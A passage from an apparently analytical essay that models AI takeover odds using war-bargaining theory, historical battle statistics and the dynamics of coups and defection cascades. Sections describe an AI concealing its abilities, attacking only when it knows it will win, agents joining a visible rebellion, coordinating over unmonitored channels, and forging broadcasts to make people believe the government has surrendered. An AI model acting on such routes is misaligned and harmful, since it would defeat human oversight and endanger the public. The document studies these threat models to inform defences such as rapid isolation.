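The discussion so far has assumed a single forecaster, but each side in a conflict makes its own estimate of relative strength. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. According to a 1973 summary in Kirkus Reviews, he held that peace returns when the combatants roughly agree on who is stronger. On this view, fighting is partly a destructive way of measuring r.

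The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked how leaders could rationally disagree. He pointed out that the two sides can have conflicting estimates, but there is only one true probability that a given side would win. If each side believes it has an 80% chance, the estimates add up to 160% and at least one of them is wrong. He listed three possible causes:

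- emotional bias, such as believing nationalist talk about the courage of one's own soldiers
- the complexity of war, which can lead analysts with the same facts to different conclusions
- private information about weapons, plans, morale or what allies will do

Two perfectly rational sides can disagree about who is stronger only if at least one has private information, because with the same facts they would reach the same estimate. Fearon also corrected Blainey by pointing out that war can occur without disagreement about strength, since bargaining can fail for other reasons.

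In his main example of misjudged strength, Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed, but Japan attacked and won. The Japanese chief of staff had put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew better than any European power how much its own untested army had improved. It could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

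An AI system could know the power ratio better than humans for similar reasons. It might conceal some of its abilities or know which other systems would join it. Even without secrets, a more capable system might work out more from facts that both sides have. Suppose there is a sharp threshold, humans put the chance of takeover at 10%, and the AI system knows r exactly and acts only if it will win. Humans would then have a 90% chance of seeing no attempt and a 10% chance of seeing a successful one. They would never see a failed attempt, even if their own forecast rose smoothly with estimated relative power.

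In the opposite case, humans know of defences that the AI system has missed, such as a hidden monitor or an independent way to cut the power. The system might then think it has a 20% chance of success when it has none. If it is willing to act on such odds, every attempt at that ratio of power will fail. Humans could infer from these failures that it was willing to try, but not that it had come close to succeeding. They would face the same trade-off as Japan, because revealing a defence might deter an attempt but would also let the AI system plan around it.

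Both sides may also make the same error. Neither has experience of a takeover, and an AI system trained largely on human writing may have absorbed human misconceptions about how governments or armies would respond. If so, agreement between the sides would not show that their estimate is accurate, just as agreement among European observers gave the Russians little useful information in 1904. The main exception was Britain, Japan's ally, which knew the Japanese forces better.

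Even without secrets, two sides can disagree about what counts as power. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) cites Blainey's account of the months before the First World War, when British leaders expected to win because of their country's financial strength and German leaders because of their military technology and strategy. Each side could know about the other's advantage and still disagree about which would decide the war. Similarly, people who judge an AI system by its computing power could disagree about how strong it is with people who judge it by the offices and weapons it controls.

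Each side can also learn about r from what the other does. Baliga and Sjöström model two sides that each know their own strength but not their opponent's. Suppose each side's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its lead in strength. If war costs each side 5% of the prize and peace leaves each with half, in equilibrium a side attacks whenever its strength is above 0.25.

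A side with strength 0.3 therefore attacks, although it would beat an average opponent only 42% of the time. Its choice matters only if the opponent stays peaceful, and peaceful opponents are weak enough that it would beat them 57% of the time. If it learns that the opponent has also decided to attack, its estimated chance of winning falls to 37%. Baliga and Sjöström use this effect to explain Blainey's observation that leaders often become gloomier just before a war. Humans who discovered a takeover attempt under way would have a similar reason to raise their estimate of the AI side's power, unless they knew that the system was badly informed or reckless.

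### What a smooth forecast justifies

For a single decision, a 10% risk carries the same expected loss whether it comes from ignorance or chance, so a smooth forecast is a good reason to become more concerned as the estimated power ratio rises. If the estimate is good to a factor of two, the forecast passes 1% when the estimated ratio is only a fifth of r*. Precautions could become stricter from that point on, and people convinced that takeover has a sharp threshold have as much reason to want this as anyone else.

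Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, rely on this equivalence in a model of two states racing to build superintelligence. The leader's chance of winning follows the difference form with k equal to 1/σ, where σ is what they call technological uncertainty. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 88% if σ is 0.1 and 73% if σ is 0.2. They describe σ both as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and as randomness in the race. Combining the two is harmless in a one-time race between equally informed states, but they would have different effects if a state could try again or knew more than its rival. They leave uncertainty about the size of the lead to later work.

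A smooth rise in the expected odds of takeover with relative power is not evidence that a weak attempt has a real chance of success. It doesn't imply that some early attempts will succeed by luck, or that a failed attempt came close to succeeding. It also doesn't show that weak attempts will happen, since a better-informed AI system may see that it would lose.

Ignorance and chance also call for different remedies. If a 10% forecast comes from ignorance, a perfect measurement of r and r* would move it to 0% nine times in ten and to 100% otherwise, so testing what AI systems can do and how defences hold up is very valuable. If the 10% comes from common shocks, better measurement won't change it. To reduce the risk, humans would have to lower the power ratio or make their defences less exposed to a single surprise or a single person's decision.

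Measurement error can also mislead anyone who estimates decisiveness from past conflicts. Suppose real battles follow the ratio form with m = 10, but estimates of the two sides' relative strength are accurate only to a factor of 1.5. A curve fitted to those estimates would have a transition width of about 3.1 instead of 1.55, and m would appear to be about 4.

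## Estimates from recorded battles and wars

Recorded battles are the largest body of evidence on how often the weaker side wins a fight. Estimates of the curve range from so flat that being outnumbered hardly matters to slightly steeper than the ratio form with m = 3. Part of this range probably comes from differences in how researchers measured power.

### Two sets of battles

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted success functions to two sets of battles. The first covers 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and measures power by the number of soldiers. The second has 188 observations from the Second World War, collected by Trevor Dupuy, and measures power by his combat power ratio, which accounts for numbers, weapons and circumstances such as terrain.

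The seventeenth-century records list a winner and a loser for each battle. Hwang chose at random which of the two to treat as side 1, since side 1 would otherwise have won every time. The fits also allow for some armies being better than others.

| | Seventeenth-century Europe | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of power | Number of soldiers | Combat power ratio |
| Decisiveness (m), with standard error | 0.70 (0.12) | 3.42 (0.68) |
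| Transition width | About 500 | 3.6 |
| Chance with twice the opponent's power | 62% | 91% |
| Chance with a tenth of it | 17% | 0.04% |
| Results the curve predicts correctly | 68% | 84% |

By these estimates, an army of 31,000 would beat an equally good army of 21,000 only 57% of the time in the seventeenth century. An army with the same advantage in combat power would win 79% of the time in the Second World War. Both estimates are imprecise, and a range of two standard errors either way puts the transition width between about 100 and 13,000 for the older battles and between 2.5 and 8 for the newer ones. The estimated chances for a side with a tenth of its opponent's power depend mostly on the formula, because armies outnumbered ten to one rarely choose to fight.

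For the older battles, Hwang also compared the ratio form with the difference form. The fitted difference form gives an army with 10,000 extra soldiers a 55% chance of winning, whether it has 11,000 against 1,000 or 60,000 against 50,000. The fitted ratio form gives 84% in the first case and 53% in the second. The ratio form fits much better, with the actual results about 300,000 times more probable under it than under the difference form.

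Hwang then fitted a wider family of curves, with a parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, and estimated it at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22. This parameter also determines whether larger battles are more predictable. At 0, decisiveness grows in proportion to the size of the armies, and at 1 it does not depend on their size. The attrition models, in which decisiveness grows with the square root of size, correspond to 0.5, almost three standard errors below the estimate.

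The attrition models fail even more clearly at predicting decisiveness. The average army in this sample had about 21,000 soldiers. If each soldier had fallen independently under the square law, m would have been about 300 instead of 0.7. Whatever made these battles hard to predict did not average out across thousands of soldiers. It could have been shocks that affected a whole army at once, such as a commander's mistake, or differences between the armies that a headcount misses.

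Battle data are much less useful for working out what kind of luck is involved, although this greatly affects the odds for very weak attackers. Jia and colleagues review attempts to choose between logistic and bell-curve luck in other kinds of contest. One comparison favoured the bell curve and another the logistic curve. Batchelder concluded in a 1983 survey that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data, and Stern later found almost no difference between the two curves in a study of baseball results.

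### What a headcount leaves out

In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) studied what determines success in battle, using data on battles from 1600 to 1973. They found that numerical superiority remained crucial throughout, contrary to the emphasis on technology in the writing of the time. Leadership, morale and surprise also continued to matter as weapons improved.

In *Military Power* (2004), which Hwang summarises, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the results of modern wars depend heavily on "force employment", the doctrine and tactics that armies use. Depending on how the two sides fight, an advantage in numbers can be almost irrelevant. Dupuy's finding that German units outperformed Allied ones, based on 81 engagements in 1943–44, is consistent with this. Dupuy also doubted that technology alone decides battles, according to the Dupuy Institute's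 *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*.

These findings can all be true, because numbers can raise the chance of winning on average even if skill decides many individual battles. But if skill varies a lot and the data leave it out, the fitted curve will be flatter than the curve for true power. Armies have struggled to define true power. The term "combat power" entered American army doctrine in the 1920s, but the Dupuy Institute notes that the army did not specifically define it until 1982.

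*Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) looked at conventional wars between 1932 and 2003 and measured power by which side, if any, controlled the air in the decisive battle. Air superiority predicted the winner of the war better than other well-known factors. However, a side usually has to fight for control of the air, so the result partly shows that sides which win the early fighting go on to win the rest. It is weaker evidence of how well one could have predicted the winner before the war.

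The Kiel Institute's *Empirical Study* (2025) covers military spending in more than 700 conflicts between 1977 and 2013. It estimates that raising spending by 10% of GDP increases a side's chance of success by 32 percentage points. If the two sides start with even odds and the opponent's spending doesn't change, this implies an m of roughly 0.9 in the ratio form for a country that goes from 2.5% of GDP to 12.5%, a fivefold increase. For one that goes from 5% to 15%, m is roughly 1.4.

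In theory, a war made up of many independent battles should be more decisive than a single battle. The Kiel figure shows no sign of this, but military spending is only an indirect measure of fighting strength. Much of it goes on pensions, bases and weapons that never reach the battlefield, and new spending takes years to produce trained units.

### The 3:1 rule

According to a well-known military rule of thumb, an attacker needs more than three times the defender's strength on each main line of advance to win. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* lists several objections: the rule is vague about which units to count, there is little evidence for it, and its derivation is not rigorous. Some critics regard it as only a crude heuristic because reliable data for testing it don't exist.

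Even if the three-to-one rule is right, it gives only one point on the success curve, which isn't enough to determine the curve's steepness, m. If three-to-one superiority gives the attacker a 90% chance of winning, m is 2 when equal strength gives even odds, but 5.4 when the attacker needs twice the defender's strength for even odds. If three-to-one superiority gives only an even chance, the rule can't be used to estimate m.

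The rule is also hard to reconcile with Lanchester's square law, under which three attackers per defender would be the break-even point only if each defender were nine times as effective as each attacker. Under the linear law, three times would be enough.

The path-integral paper starts from the square law and adds random shocks. It treats the two forces as a pair of interacting particles that are constantly being jostled, as pollen grains are in water. For forces of A and B units with effectiveness a and b, every possible course of the battle gets a weight of e^(−S), where

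S = ∫ [ (dA/dt + bB)² / (2bAB) + (dB/dt + aA)² / (2aAB) ] dt

The bracketed terms in the numerator measure how far each side's losses depart from Lanchester's equations. A battle that follows the equations exactly has an S of zero and the highest weight, and the weight falls as a battle departs further from them. The probability of a result is the sum of the weights of all the courses a battle could take to reach it.

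In the paper's model, a ratio of three to one is sufficient under some conditions but not others, depending on how effective each side's units are and how many losses each side will tolerate before giving up.

The model's assumption about luck has a larger effect on the steepness of the curve. If both forces double, the top and bottom of each fraction in S become four times larger, so S doesn't change. As long as each side gives up after losing a fixed share of its force, the odds then depend only on the ratio between the two sides. This agrees with Hwang's finding that larger battles were no more predictable. But the result depends on the assumption that random shocks grow in proportion to the armies, and nothing in the model explains why they should.

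Analysts have also compared Lanchester's equations with the course of particular battles, including Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes. Hwang cites two studies that found good agreement for Iwo Jima, while the path-integral paper reports that simulations of specific battles often diverge from the historical record. Even a perfect fit would reveal little about the success curve, because it would show how losses accumulated in one battle with one winner, not how often a side with that much power would win.

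### How mismeasured power flattens the curve

Suppose the true power ratio varies from battle to battle, and that the natural logarithm of the ratio has standard deviation τ. Historians record it with an error whose standard deviation is σ. The share of the variation in the records that is real is

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If both the true ratios and the errors follow bell curves, someone who fits the ratio form to the recorded ratios will find a decisiveness of roughly

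m_fitted ≈ λm / √(1 + λm²σ²/2.9)

where m is the true decisiveness. The λ on top is the usual attenuation factor from statistics. When the records show a very lopsided battle, part of the imbalance is likely to be error, so the sides were probably closer in strength than they appear. The square root reflects the doubt that remains about the true ratio, which blurs the curve further. (The 2.9 comes from approximating a logistic curve by a bell curve.)

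For example, suppose the true m is 3, the true ratio typically varies by a factor of 2, and the records are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The fitted m is then about 1.9. If the true ratio typically varies by a factor of 1.5, the fitted m falls to 1.3, because more of the recorded variation is error. The fitted m is therefore further below the true m when the sample contains few lopsided battles.

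When the recorded numbers are accurate but leave out a factor unrelated to them, such as training, λ is 1 and only the square root affects the fitted m. If takeover or victory in battle had a perfectly sharp threshold in true power, the fitted m would then be about 1.7/σ.

For a threshold to produce Hwang's curves for the Second World War, the omitted differences would have to change the power ratio by a typical factor of 1.6. Errors of that size seem quite likely in any rating of combat power, so the data are equally compatible with a sharp threshold and with accurate ratings where outcomes depend a good deal on luck.

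For the seventeenth century, the omitted differences would need to amount to a factor of about 11, even after Hwang's adjustments for particular armies. Training and leadership alone are unlikely to have varied that much. Inaccurate headcounts would lower the required factor. If the true ratio of numbers typically varied by a factor of 1.4 and the errors in the records were just as large, it would fall to about 3.3. That is still large enough to suggest that real chance played some part, unless the choice of which battles to fight also flattened the curve.

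### Battles that nobody fights

Armies don't meet at random, because a commander who expects to lose may retreat, negotiate or surrender, and then there may be no battle to record.

Commanders decide whether to fight partly on the basis of things that historians can't measure, and this distorts the curve. If they looked only at numbers, their choices would remove lopsided battles from the data but would not otherwise distort it. Suppose m is 3 and an army has half as many soldiers as its enemy. Half of such armies are as effective per soldier as the enemy and have an 11% chance of winning. The other half are twice as effective per soldier, so their chance is 50%. If all of them fought, outnumbered armies would win 31% of the time. If only the better ones accept battle, outnumbered armies will win half of the recorded battles, and a researcher who counts soldiers will conclude that numbers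 make no difference.

Selection of this kind could explain a good part of the flat seventeenth-century curve. It would also affect any record of takeover attempts. If AI systems attempted a takeover only when they had some hidden advantage, the apparently weak systems that tried would succeed surprisingly often. That success rate would not apply to the weak systems that chose not to try.

Another bias arises when effort responds to how the fight is going. Jia and colleagues give the example of basketball teams, which often rest their best players when they are far ahead or far behind late in a game, so the result affects effort as well as effort affecting the result. In a study of American professional basketball, Jia dropped every game in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, and every game after March 31, when some teams already knew where they would finish.

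In war, this bias can go either way. A count of everyone who took part will make numbers look more decisive than they were if the winning side brought up more troops to exploit its success, and less decisive if a side sent its reserves to rescue a failing attack. One remedy is an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing how much effort a side makes. Research on civil conflict has used rainfall this way because it affects the economy.

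In *How does size matter for military success?*, Mildenberger and Pietri (2018) used battles in virtual worlds to compare four forms of success function, including the ratio and logistic difference forms. They chose these battles to try to avoid both measurement error and feedback. A computer records what each side brings, which solves the problem of counting forces, but players risk far less than soldiers do, so they may accept fights that a real army would avoid.

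### From armies to AI systems

The values of m from these studies describe how well a particular measure of power predicts victory, so they can't be applied directly to takeover. Someone who forecasts takeover from a crude index, such as the amount of computing power on each side, is like a historian who counts soldiers. For such a forecast, the seventeenth-century curve may be a better guide to the uncertainty than the Second World War curve. The seventeenth-century curve gives a side with a tenth of the opposing power a 17% chance of winning, but this shouldn't be taken as an AI's real chance of takeover. The two sets of battles give estimates for that case that differ by a factor of more than 400, and neither contains much direct evidence about it.

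Biddle's argument suggests that measures of force size could miss an especially large part of an AI's military power. Planning, coordination and deception are closer to force employment than to force size, and an AI system might be much better or much worse at them than its hardware would suggest. The Germans in Dupuy's data were somewhat more effective than their opponents, but both sides were human armies with similar weapons and training. No battle in these datasets involves a gap in ability like the one people expect between humans and a superintelligence.

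Another obstacle is that humans and AI systems have no record of fighting each other for control. Jia and colleagues explain that contestants can be rated from their results only if, however they are divided into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. If the groups have never met, there is no basis for comparing them. If one group has won every time, the data can't put an upper limit on its advantage. A long run of human victories over weak AI systems would therefore show that humans were stronger in those contests, but not how close the AI systems were to winning.

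Success functions can also change over time. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) lists these changes, called structural breaks, among the problems of estimating how military capacity turns into victory. The difference between Hwang's two samples might reflect a structural break, or it might come entirely from the different measures of power. Because both the period and the measure differ between the samples, comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

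The finding most likely to carry over to AI takeover is that battles between large forces are much less predictable than they would be if each combatant's luck were independent. This is another reason to doubt that the number of copies of an AI model would by itself create a sharp threshold for takeover. A threshold could still come from something else, such as an advantage in skill so large that no plausible accident could reverse it.

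## Coups, revolts and shifts of allegiance

Battle records at least begin with two armies of roughly known size. When someone tries to seize power inside a state, most soldiers, police and officials belong to neither side at first. Many wait to see who is likely to win, so each side's power is partly a result of the contest.

Suppose a country has 100 military units. The plotters command 10, the government can rely on 30, and the other 60 are undecided. If the undecided units obey the government, the power ratio r is 10/90, or 0.11. If they join the plotters, r is 70/30, or 2.3, which is 21 times higher even though the country has no new soldiers or weapons. No success function can give the odds here without an account of how the 60 units will choose.

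### Thresholds for joining

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as joining a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before he does. People who gain more from rioting, or who fear arrest less, have lower thresholds.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. The crowds are almost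 identical, yet a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

To find where a riot stops, write F(y) for the share of people whose threshold is y or less. If a share y(t) has joined by time t, the share at the next step is

y(t + 1) = F(y(t))

and growth ends where F(y) = y. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. By this equation, a standard deviation of 12 leaves about 4 rioters, while a standard deviation of 13 brings out everyone.

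Observers rarely know thresholds that precisely. Suppose they know only that each person's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, independently of the others. All 100 people then join 2.7% of the time, and at least half of them join about 9% of the time. If ten people are certain to act whatever the others do, the chance that at least half join rises to about 80%, and with twenty such people it is about 99%. So the odds rise steeply with early support, even for an observer who can't predict what any individual will do.

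Real forecasters often don't know how thresholds are distributed either. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people under a repressive government hide their opposition, which he called preference falsification. Neither the government nor its opponents can then tell how many people would join a revolt, or how soon. He used this to explain why the 1989 Eastern European revolutions surprised almost everyone but seemed inevitable afterwards.

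Cascades partly support both sides of the disagreement about takeover. The outcome jumps at a certain level of early support, but since nobody can locate the jump beforehand, the forecast probability of success should rise gradually with that support. Some of the gradual rise also reflects real chance. If one absent person can stop a riot, a crowd that fails one day might succeed the next.

### The regime-change game

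Soldiers in a coup may have to choose a side before they can see what others have done. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed such choices, initially for speculators attacking a currency. Later work applied the same approach to the fall of governments.

In the simplest version, many people each decide whether to join a revolt. The government falls if at least a share s of them join, so s measures the government's strength. Each person prefers to join if the chance that the government falls is at least c. Harsh punishment for failed rebels raises c, while the threat that a victorious revolt would punish those who had stayed loyal lowers it.

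When everyone knows s exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, and the model can't predict which will occur. Either everyone joins because they expect the others to, or nobody does because they expect the others to stay at home.

Small private errors remove this ambiguity. Suppose each person has a private estimate of s, with an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and no other information about s. People join if their estimate is below some cutoff x*. If the government's true strength is s, the share who join is

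Φ((x* − s)/σ)

At the critical strength s*, this share is just large enough to bring the government down:

s* = Φ((x* − s*)/σ)

A person whose estimate is exactly x* must be indifferent between joining and staying out. The government falls if s is below s*, so for this person the chance of that has to equal c:

Φ((s* − x*)/σ) = c

The two Φ terms are mirror images on the bell curve, so they add up to 1. Therefore s* + c = 1, or

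s* = 1 − c

The result does not depend on σ, the size of the error. If people need a 30% chance of success before they join, the government falls whenever the revolt needs 70% of them or fewer.

This result holds because a person at the cutoff has no idea whether his estimate is higher or lower than other people's. As far as he can tell, the share who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that it reaches s* is 1 − s*.

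Private errors lead to a single cutoff because a few people will have extreme estimates. Someone whose estimate is far below 0 thinks the government will collapse unaided, so he joins regardless of what others do. People with slightly higher estimates can expect some support from people like him, so they join too, and this chain of reasoning continues up the scale. A similar chain runs down from people who think the government is unbeatable, and the two meet at x*. If everyone knew that s was 0.5, nobody would hold an extreme view or suspect anyone else of holding one, so neither chain could start.

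In the example with 60 undecided units, suppose that 50 of the 100 units are enough to win. The table shows the force that the plotters must command at the start for the undecided units to join them.

| Chance of success that undecided units require (c) | Share of undecided units the plotters can count on winning over, at most | Units the plotters need at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 8 |
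| 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 70% | 30% | 32 |

The threshold is perfectly sharp in each row, but its position changes by a factor of four depending on what bystanders stand to gain or lose. Someone who counted only soldiers and weapons would miss this shift.

Shared information can bring the ambiguity back. Suppose everyone also hears a public report about s, whose error has standard deviation σ_p. The model then guarantees a single cutoff only if

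σ ≤ √(2π) × σ_p²

If the public report is accurate to 0.1, private estimates must be accurate to 0.025 to rule out two self-fulfilling outcomes. If they are less accurate, people rely so heavily on the report that both outcomes can exist again, and the result may depend on what people expect of one another. This helps explain why plotters try to capture radio stations.

### How often coups succeed

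Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled a list of coups that they still update. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490. About half of the 491 coups counted in *Coups and regimes* succeeded. In Africa, 109 of 220 attempts succeeded, according to the Noon Post. These totals may soon change, since Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and have announced substantial revisions.

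The success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois includes conspiracies as well as coups that went ahead, and lists 1,161 events in the February 2026 version of its dataset. Many plots end before anyone outside notices them. In Japan in 1931, a society of mid-ranking officers planned two coups and abandoned both when it became clear that senior generals had withdrawn their support or were about to resist. Counting every plot of this kind would lower the success rate.

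Selection also affects which coup attempts go ahead. *Coups and regimes* points out that a failed coup can bring prison, exile or death, sometimes for the plotters' families too, so plotters are unlikely to act without some assurance of success. A random group of officers who attempted a coup would therefore have much less than an even chance of succeeding. The same selection problem arises with battles, because commanders decline to fight some of them.

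Even so, a success rate of about half means that at least some plotters acted when their true odds were 50% or worse. They may have overrated their support, or feared arrest if they waited. Either way, the prospect of ruin did not make all of them wait until they were almost sure to win. An AI system's threshold for attempting a takeover could be quite different, but the record of coups is evidence against assuming that every attacker waits that long.

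### Why soldiers change sides

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He used a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reviews the two older theories that Singh rejected, which treat a coup either as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins or as an election among officers that the more popular side wins.

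Singh instead described a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing. Both sides want to govern the country and neither wants a ruinous civil war, so soldiers usually surrender or flee once their side starts losing. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little influence on which side they supported. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they chose the side that seemed more likely to win.

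Singh also found that the chance of success rises with the rank of the plotters. Generals can use their connections and influence to make a coup look certain to succeed, while junior officers more often have to fight. On its own, this finding doesn't favour his theory over the battle theory, since generals usually also command more troops. The interviews are more direct evidence, though people who ended up on the winning side may not remember their motives accurately.

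Two cases with opposite outcomes show that initial strength can be a poor predictor of who wins. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted them. By Singh's account, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread the story, partly through misinformation, that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that many officers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled their planned attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

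In Madagascar in October 2025, weeks of protests over poor public services had weakened President Andry Rajoelina. According to ISS Africa's *The Madagascar upheaval*, CAPSAT, an elite army unit, suddenly switched sides and Rajoelina fled. The head of the constitutional court declared the presidency vacant, and the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took over. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted* notes that the same unit helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

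A simple count of forces would have favoured the plotters in Moscow and probably the president in Madagascar. But these cases don't show that force is irrelevant. CAPSAT was an elite unit, and it changed sides late, after the protests had shown how little support the president had. A less well-placed unit might not have started a cascade.

### What broadcasts can and can't do

Singh thinks that plotters should capture the main broadcaster and use it to announce that they have already won, rather than to explain why their cause is just. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), he says that simultaneity is what matters. Everyone who hears a national broadcast knows that everyone else has heard it too, which is not true of messages on social media. In the regime-change game, a broadcast corresponds to the public report that makes outcomes self-fulfilling.

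The attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 partly fits this account. In the early afternoon, when nobody was sure whether Hitler was alive, the conspirators persuaded many officers that the whole army had joined them. But they failed to take the radio stations. After Joseph Goebbels announced by radio that Hitler had survived, even some of the conspirators' supporters deserted.

Broadcasts don't always work, though. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters occupied a major television station and declared victory. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh criticised them for having a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, so that viewers couldn't tell who was behind the coup. They also left CNN Türk on the air, and President Erdoğan used it to address the country. Crowds then surrounded the plotters' tanks. Orbach takes this as a sign that Singh was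 too quick to dismiss street protests, and that his advice is dated because no single station can control what people hear in a modern country.

In Benin, armed men also announced on state television that they had seized control, on 7 December 2025, but the government was back in full control a day later, as allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports. The presidential guard, regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened against them, according to DW and ADF Magazine. Foreign forces have less reason than local officers to join whoever seems to be winning, since they don't have to live under the new government.

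Orbach mainly objects that Singh leaves out ideology. In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several leaders. The army's senior generals were divided on the first day, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion. Most officers regarded his authority as divine, so nobody important could still support the rebels, and the revolt ended within days.

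This case counts against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter, but it fits the coordination game quite well. Each officer knew that the others would obey the emperor, so from the order they could also predict what the others would do. Shared beliefs also limit which victories plotters can plausibly announce. Orbach writes that in 1944 officers on both sides believed German soldiers would never follow a coup while Hitler lived, so the conspirators' claims of universal support weren't credible once people knew he had survived.

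It is also unclear how far Singh's conclusions apply elsewhere. Seven of his eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and his data leave out the many coups in Europe, China and Japan before the Second World War.

### AI systems that join a winner

A run of this kind could also begin among AI agents if one visibly rebelled. Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives two reasons why others might join, besides hoping to share the gains. They might fear that the first rebel's capture would leave them worse off, perhaps because humans would tighten control over all AI systems. The rebellion could also cause enough disruption to improve every rebel agent's chances of success. The agents wouldn't need to have communicated beforehand, since the others would know from seeing the first one rebel that it was time to act.

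How a run of defections would develop depends on how much the agents differ. If 100 agents have thresholds spread from 0 to 99, a few will probably rebel before the rest, and operators may notice. If they are all copies of one model with a threshold of 30, none will rebel until 30 others have, and then all of them will. A long period without defections could mean either that the agents are loyal or that their threshold has not yet been reached.

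Copies of a single AI model may also come close to playing the regime-change game without private errors. If they have the same information and reason in the same way, each can work out what the others will do without hearing from them. The game then has two equilibria, and we can't use it to predict which one the copies will settle on. In practice, the copies would see different documents and work for different users, so they would have some private information, but perhaps too little to matter.

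Human institutions could also join an apparent winner. A company or ministry that depends on an AI system for its daily work might go along with it if resistance looked pointless, and others might follow. AI systems could speed this up by making people think that everyone else had already given in. A forged video of a president surrendering, for example, would serve the same purpose as a radio station captured in a coup. The Council on Foreign Relations advises officials to treat information as a battlefield during a coup, because perceptions can drive the outcome, and notes that AI already helps to produce and spread false narratives.

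One way to stop such a run could be to prevent agents from coordinating. Carlsmith suggests that they may need channels that humans don't monitor or can't understand, and that denying them such channels could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman. He thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones. Denying them channels also wouldn't be enough if other agents could see a rebellion, since they could respond to the rebellion itself.

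Responding quickly would help humans contain a revolt. In Granovetter's simplest model, everyone who joins the riot stays in it. If police had taken away the first window-breaker before anyone else reacted, the riot in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 would have stopped at one person. Likewise, operators who could isolate a rebelling system within minutes might keep the number of active rebels below the next agent's threshold. In Carlsmith's example, two agents escape six months apart, which may give humans time to deal with the first before the second acts.

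Governments could also raise c, the chance of success that bystanders require before they join. In the example with 60 undecided units, raising c from 30% to 70% quadruples the force an attacker needs at the start. To influence human officials, governments might promise to protect anyone who refuses an AI system's orders and to prosecute anyone who helps it. Such promises only matter if people expect the government to survive, so they would work best if made well before a crisis. A reliable way for leaders to prove that they are alive and in charge would also help, as Erdoğan's appearance on television did.

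People may also be much less willing to side with an AI system than soldiers are to side with a colonel. Officers who change sides in a coup usually expect to keep their jobs and live in much the same country. If most people thought rule by an AI system would be intolerable, and knew others agreed, a show of strength might win the system few supporters, just as the Japanese rebels lost support after the emperor spoke. This protection would be weaker if people didn't know an AI system was behind the side they were joining.

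## Published models of conflict between humans and AI

Few published models describe a fight between AI systems and humans, and most of them assume a contest success function without justification. In some, the stronger side always wins, and in one, the AI side wins whenever it tries. Only some of these models' conclusions still hold if the odds of winning rise smoothly with relative power.

### When the stronger side always wins

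In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans studied an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He placed it in a "jungle economy", where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything, so the outcome depends only on who is stronger, which is a pure threshold. Humans are ranked by strength, and the AI starts at the bottom but can spend resources to become stronger. If each gain in strength brings in more resources than the AI spends to get it, the AI ends up with everything.

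Gans then reverses this result by assuming that an AI can gain power only by switching on another AI that specialises in doing so. That second AI would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would take everything from the first. The paperclip AI faces the same control problem as humans, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

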